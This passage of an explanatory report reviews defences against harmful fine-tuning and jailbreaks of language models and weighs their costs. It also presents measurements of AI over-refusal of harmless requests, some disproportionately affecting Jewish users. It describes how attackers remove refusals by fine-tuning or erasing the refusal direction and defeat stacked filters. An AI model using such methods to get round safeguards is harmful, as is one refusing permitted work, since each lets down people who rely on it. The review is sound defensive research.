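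(distance from θ*)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (starting distance from θ*)²

Earlier researchers tried to protect models by making κ large. With κ = 1,000, the attacker's remaining squared distance halves in at most about 693 steps, and with κ = 10,000 it halves in at most about 6,931. But these are upper limits, and training may go much faster, so the formula doesn't guarantee the defender any delay.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a lower limit too, which also depends on how steep the harmful loss is along the attacker's path. Their defence, BECON, raises κ and flattens the loss around the released weights. The mathematics is only a guide, because the loss of a real model is not a simple bowl and the proof assumes that the attacker uses all the data in every update.

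They compared BECON with TAR and RepNoise on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge marked as harmful.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

All three defences end at nearly the same level, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Which defence lasts longest depends on the threshold, since BECON takes the most passes to reach 10% but RepNoise takes the most to reach 20%. An attacker who makes larger updates also needs far fewer than a hundred passes. In a separate test with such updates, all three defences reached between 52% and 55% after only five.

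### Weaker attackers

Hardening does better against a restricted attacker. Hossain and colleagues weakened one of their fine-tuning attacks by limiting it to 64 updates and making only 2% of the data harmful. They then tuned the settings of two defences against the strongest such attack they could find. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every harmfulness score was 0.82 or higher, even with the tuned settings.

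Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in a simulated fine-tuning service. A customer submitted 1,000 training examples, of which 80% were school mathematics and 20% were harmful questions and answers. After training, a Llama 2 model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time, compared with 9.1% for Booster and 3.7% for BECON. The BECON model also learned the mathematics better than the ordinary one.

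These results are useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, since it controls the length of training and can screen the data. They may also matter for people who download a model and weaken its refusals by accident. They give little reassurance about a criminal who has the weights and can train for any length of time on any data.

### Claimed and tested resistance

Casper and colleagues note that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but they know of no outside test in which a defence lasted more than several hundred training steps. Models protected by methods that last longer tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

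Part of that gap arises because some figures count examples and others count steps. A step usually covers a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make only about 313 steps. But TAR's original claim was in steps, so the difference in units doesn't explain the fall from 5,000 steps to hundreds.

Developers rarely publish tests of this kind before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. Some designs still lack an outside test. SEAM had some of the best results in its designers' own tests, but none of the fine-tuning experiments above included it.

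### What a fair test needs

Each failure above suggests a requirement for later tests.

| Weakness in earlier tests | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A single run hid the runs that succeed | Repeat every attack with several seeds, and report the worst result as well as the average |
| The designers chose the software and settings | Let an outside team use standard software and search freely |
| The attack stopped after a fixed number of steps | Continue until harmfulness levels off, and publish the scores along the way |
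| The defence had already damaged the model | Measure ability against the original model, both before and after the attack |
| Nobody attacked an unprotected model in the same way | Give the original model the same attacks and the same amount of searching |
| Testers took a low score as proof that knowledge had gone | Train on harmless data, and ask the questions in more than one format |

Testers should also try attacks other than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences against fine-tuning can fail against attackers who don't fine-tune at all. They propose an extra training objective, ART, that developers can add to existing defences. It made such attacks 10% to 20% less successful.

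A test that met these requirements could express durability as a ratio. Let B(h) be the least training that any attack needs to bring harmfulness up to a level h while the model keeps at least 90% of the original model's ability. Then

durability ratio = B(h) for the hardened model / B(h) for the original model

Testers should report the ratio for several values of the threshold h, because the ranking of RepNoise and BECON changed with the threshold. They also need to count the training used in failed attempts. Suppose the original model fails after 20 updates on the first try, while the hardened one fails after 500, but only with one in ten combinations of settings. The first attacker then needs about 5,000 updates on average, which gives a ratio of 250. Anyone who copies the successful settings needs only 500, which gives a ratio of 25.

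A model that had lost most of its ability before the attack would get a misleadingly high score on this measure, because no attacker could meet the 90% condition. To qualify, a hardened model should therefore have to keep nearly all of the original's ability, perhaps 95%. TAR kept about 40% in the TamperBench test.

### A result that would show hardening works

A high ratio isn't enough if the original model is very easy to corrupt. If the original fails after ten steps, a ratio of 100 means the protected model fails after 1,000, which may take an attacker only minutes. The test also has to show that the total effort is large.

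Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining. Published attacks fall far below that limit. Zloczower and colleagues cut off each example at 512 tokens, so their longest run processed at most about 14 million tokens. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used to pretrain those models.

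In a convincing test, several outside teams might each get 1% of the computation used for pretraining and choose any data and method of tampering. The defence would pass if the hardened model scored within a point or two of the original on ordinary tasks, and if no team could raise its harmfulness to even half the level that the same attacks reach on the original while keeping 90% of the model's ability. The result would also have to hold for models from different families. The 1% is arbitrary, but a defence that passed would have withstood far stronger attacks than those that beat current defences.

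A less ambitious result would still be useful. If outside teams consistently needed a hundred times as much training, and at least tens of thousands of steps, to corrupt the hardened model, hardening would stop many casual attackers, at least until someone shared an altered copy. No defence in these tests has met even that standard without a serious loss of ability.

Any such test would have to include large models. The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that there seems to be no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, one harmful fine-tuning attack brought the undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83. Greater size gave the undefended model no protection against that attack. A defence that passed on a small model might need more training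 to install on a large one, or might fail sooner.

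## What each fix costs the developer and the attacker

No fix has stopped every attacker, so Anthropic and Casper et al. both settle for making attacks take more resources. Sceptics doubt that this is enough. Most attackers have limited resources, but one who succeeds can share the method. If 100 people use a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find, the search took an average of 18 minutes per user.

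If a jailbreak for a closed model is shared and many people use it, the provider is more likely to notice and patch it. An altered copy of an open-weight model keeps working however many people download it. Making an attack harder by the same amount therefore does more good on a closed model.

### What developers pay

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic reports that filters once added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and now add about 1%. Staff time may matter more. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, but it has not published what that cost.

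Retraining a small model takes very little computation. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 6,500 examples in roughly 45 minutes, using one graphics processor. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a GPT-5 model. There seems to be no published figure for retraining a leading model on a new batch of attacks.

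Data filtering looks almost free if one counts arithmetic operations, since the most thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed only 0.83% as many as pretraining. It looks less cheap in processor time. O'Brien and colleagues ran the filter for about 1.5 days on a cluster of 80 processors, while pretraining one model took about 15,632 processor-hours. If they reserved the whole cluster, filtering used

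1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 processor-hours

or about 18% as much as pretraining. The small classifier may have used the hardware inefficiently, and the keyword search doesn't need graphics processors at all. The percentage should shrink for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model that later trains on it.

The table compares the four fixes. "No figure" marks a cost that nobody seems to have published.

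| | Patching a filter | Retraining | Hardening | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor; at most 19 days for Fable 5 | 45 minutes of training for a small model; no figure for a leading one | No figure | 1.5 days to filter, then about 5 to pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Developer's compute | About 1% more to run the model; no figure for training the patch | From under one processor-hour to the scale of GPT-Red | No total; TAR simulates at least 48,000 attack steps | 0.83% of pretraining operations |
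| Over-refusal | 0.05% of ordinary traffic; no overall rate for Fable 5 | 20% to 49.5% of harmless questions that sound dangerous | 6.2% of ordinary requests with circuit breakers, up from 2.2%; no figure for methods that resist fine-tuning | No figure |
| Lost ability | None, since the weights don't change | 3 to 7 points in school mathematics | Under 1 point for SEAM, 10.6 for TAR, in their designers' tests | About 0.5 points on four general tests |
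| Can the developer update it after release? | Closed model: yes. Open: no | Closed: yes. Open: old copies remain | Closed: yes. Open: old copies remain | Only by further training or pretraining again; old open copies remain |
| Measured cost to defeat | 30 hours for one serious flaw | No figure for retraining alone | At most several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests | Not fully defeated by 305 million tokens in one study; 100,000 tokens in another |

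The patching column mostly describes the whole filter that a patch updates, because nobody has measured how many hours a single patch adds. The refusal rates were also measured on very different requests. Even so, filters have the best-documented protection, relative to the resources they require, against people who can only send prompts. Retraining may do just as well by that measure, but no one has published a controlled comparison of the two.

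*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals on three models. The aim was to produce refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, left general ability intact and remained easy to correct with small edits. No method did all three. A developer who makes refusals hard for an attacker to remove may also make mistaken refusals hard to fix.

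### Refusing harmless requests

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that safer models did not tend to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers was almost zero (r = −0.032). The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that drew unsafe answers |
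|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. The comparison doesn't show that a developer can make one model stricter without annoying its users, because the models compared come from different developers and were tested with standard requests rather than jailbreaks designed for each model.

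Unnecessary refusals also affect some users more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts in one test but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Xie and colleagues made a single model stricter in stages, so their experiments are more useful for judging the trade-off. Their method, DeepRefusal, erases the refusal direction at random points in the network during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. A setting, p, controls how often it does this. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

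| Training | Harmless questions refused | Success of a computer-optimised string | Success of erasing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 39.5% | 62.0% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples added (p = 0) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| p = 0.3 | 23.5% | 22.0% | 73.5% |
| p = 0.5 | 28.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| p = 0.7 | 40.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| p = 1 | 49.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The over-refusal test used 200 harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a difference of three or four points may be chance. Raising p to 0.5 greatly increased protection, with a modest rise in refusals. Raising it further to 0.7 added 12 points of over-refusal and almost no further protection. Ordinary refusal training did worse than p = 0.5 in every column, so a better method can sometimes improve both safety and helpfulness.

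The method also lowered the model's rating for conversation from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. On Mistral 7B, an attack disguised as computer code still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Xie and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning.

How recovery examples affect over-refusal seems to depend on the rest of the training data. Xie and colleagues included 500 examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and their model refused fewer harmless questions with recovery examples than without them. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that training a model to refuse deeper into its answers often made it reject 10% or more of harmless requests. A probe reading the model's activations rejected almost none of the same requests, which is another point in favour of filters that use probes.

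A developer may also accept over-refusal to release a model sooner. Anthropic blocks the most dangerous cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 by design, but it also blocks a large fraction of a low-risk category that includes scanning public systems and testing encryption. Anthropic says that without its broad biology filter, it would have had to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. Biologists had to use a weaker model in the meantime, while everyone else could use the new one.

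### The share of time without an open hole

The value of a patch depends on how soon someone finds the next hole. Suppose that T is the average time from a repair to the next break, and R is the average time from that break to its repair. The share of time with no known open hole is then

T / (T + R)

Let R be 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The table also shows a repair time of one day, which is close to Sangfor's. All values are illustrative.

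| Time to the next break (T) | R = 19 days | R = 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1.5% | 23% |
| 6 days | 24% | 86% |
| 60 days | 76% | 98% |

The seven-hour figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's work on one model. The 60-day figure was chosen arbitrarily for contrast, and the 19-day figure is an upper limit on how long the repair itself took.

The share of time a model has no known hole depends only on the ratio of T, the time between breaks, to R, the repair time. Cutting the repair time from 19 days to one therefore helps as much as making the model take 19 times longer to break. To have no known hole 90% of the time, a developer needs T to be nine times R, which means 171 days between breaks if a repair takes 19 days and nine days if it takes one.

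T is calendar time, and it gets shorter when many people attack at once. If N attackers work independently, and each is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the average wait for the first success is

T = (average time for one attacker) / N

If one attacker would need 60 days to break a model, ten would need six days, and the share of time without an open hole would fall from 76% to 24%. With 100 attackers, it would fall to about 3%. Real attackers copy one another's ideas, so extra people probably shorten the time needed to break the model by less than this. Even so, a popular model needs much stronger protection than an obscure one to go without an open hole for the same share of the time.

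The formula treats every hole as equally serious and counts a hole as open even when only a friendly researcher knows about it. If attackers keep a hole secret, the result is too optimistic unless R includes the months before the developer finds out.

### Compute, data and skill

Attackers who have the weights don't have to worry about repairs. Their costs are computing, training data and skill. A common rule estimates the computing needed for training as

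operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

pretraining: 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

attack: 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

The attack takes about 1/1,800 of the computing used for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues measured a multiplier of 8.32 for pretraining instead of 6, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. This doesn't change the ratio if the attack has the same overhead.

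The attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. That is about 1/460 of the pretraining time. The share is probably this high because smaller batches use the hardware less efficiently. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the attack would cost about $100. The researchers' contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000.

The gap between the computation used for pretraining and for an attack widens as developers pretrain on more text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an attack using 300 million tokens would take 1/50,000 of the pretraining computation. A defence that relies only on increasing the amount of computation an attack needs would have to make attacks thousands of times longer.

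Data could cost the attacker much more than computing. The attack made two passes through 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected. O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling a suitable collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $20,000, the data would cost about 200 times as much as the computing.

The attacker also needs to know which papers matter and whether the training has worked. Researchers can check a model against questions with known answers, but a novice can't easily tell a correct answer about virology from a plausible mistake. This barrier does little to stop a state laboratory with its own virologists, and it disappears for everyone once somebody shares a good dataset or an altered model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that no one understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the harm it can do.

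Obtaining training data is an obstacle for attackers only if the model lacks the knowledge they want. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals may need ten examples, or none if they erase the refusal direction. The best economic argument for filtering is that it forces attackers to supply expertise, whereas the other fixes mostly require more attempts or more training.

Attackers who tamper with a model may not lose much of its ability. Across 48 combinations of models and attacks, Hossain and colleagues found that changes in harmfulness and in general ability were largely independent (a rank correlation of −0.39). Jailbreaks often reduce ability more. For example, two of them sharply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on science questions.

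### How much a second layer adds

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A second safety check adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. Cunningham and colleagues tested for this overlap on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break their systems. The mistakes of a probe and a small classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers. A system that used the probe to decide when to call the classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the computation.

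This result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same exchanges they tested on. The attacks were also recorded beforehand, so nobody could adapt them to the combined system. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could beat several stacked filters at once.

In live tests, attackers found four jailbreaks that got Anthropic's older system to answer every target question in detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the classifier that read the question and answer together, and it took 100 hours. The developer paid 50% more for computing and the attacker spent nearly four times as long, but a single jailbreak is too few to make that comparison reliable.

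Protections built into the weights can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Data filtering and circuit breakers did this in *Deep Ignorance*, but not against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

### The choice for closed and open-weight models

A provider that keeps its weights private can start with a filter, the easiest fix to reverse. Tightening the filter when someone finds a way past it, or loosening it when customers complain, takes little computing. Retraining is worth adding if the provider checks for lost ability and over-refusal each time. Hardening is harder to justify, since most attackers can't reach the weights, but it may help if the weights are stolen or someone misuses a fine-tuning service.

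Filtering a narrow science out of the pretraining data makes sense if few customers need it. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to pay to start again.

For an open-weight release, the order is almost the reverse. Patching an external filter protects only people who choose to run it. The developer has to filter the data before pretraining, harden the model as much as it can tolerate, and have outsiders attack it before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages, so the developer can monitor how people use it and adjust the safeguards while it still controls the weights.

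Strict protection removes some of the benefits of openness. The release of DeepSeek R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. People can run an open-weight model privately, whereas Fable 5's customers have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A hardened model may be more difficult to adapt for legitimate purposes, and a filtered one is less useful to vaccine researchers. A closed provider can make exceptions for vetted researchers, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to give everyone the same version.

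These benefits are hard to value. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study that credits open science with €65 billion to €95 billion a year of the European Union's economic output, and an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Both figures are analogies, and the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on open-weight AI.

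They propose deciding case by case how open a model should be, with more openness when its developer can show that the risks are under control. No hardening method has yet passed a demanding outside test without seriously reducing the model's abilities. Under their proposal, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon should therefore stay closed for now, unless its developer can show that filtering removed the danger. Weaker models, which are most of those available, could remain open.

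The main objection to withholding a model's weights is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Withholding a model may therefore delay misuse by only a year or so. Even so, a developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published.
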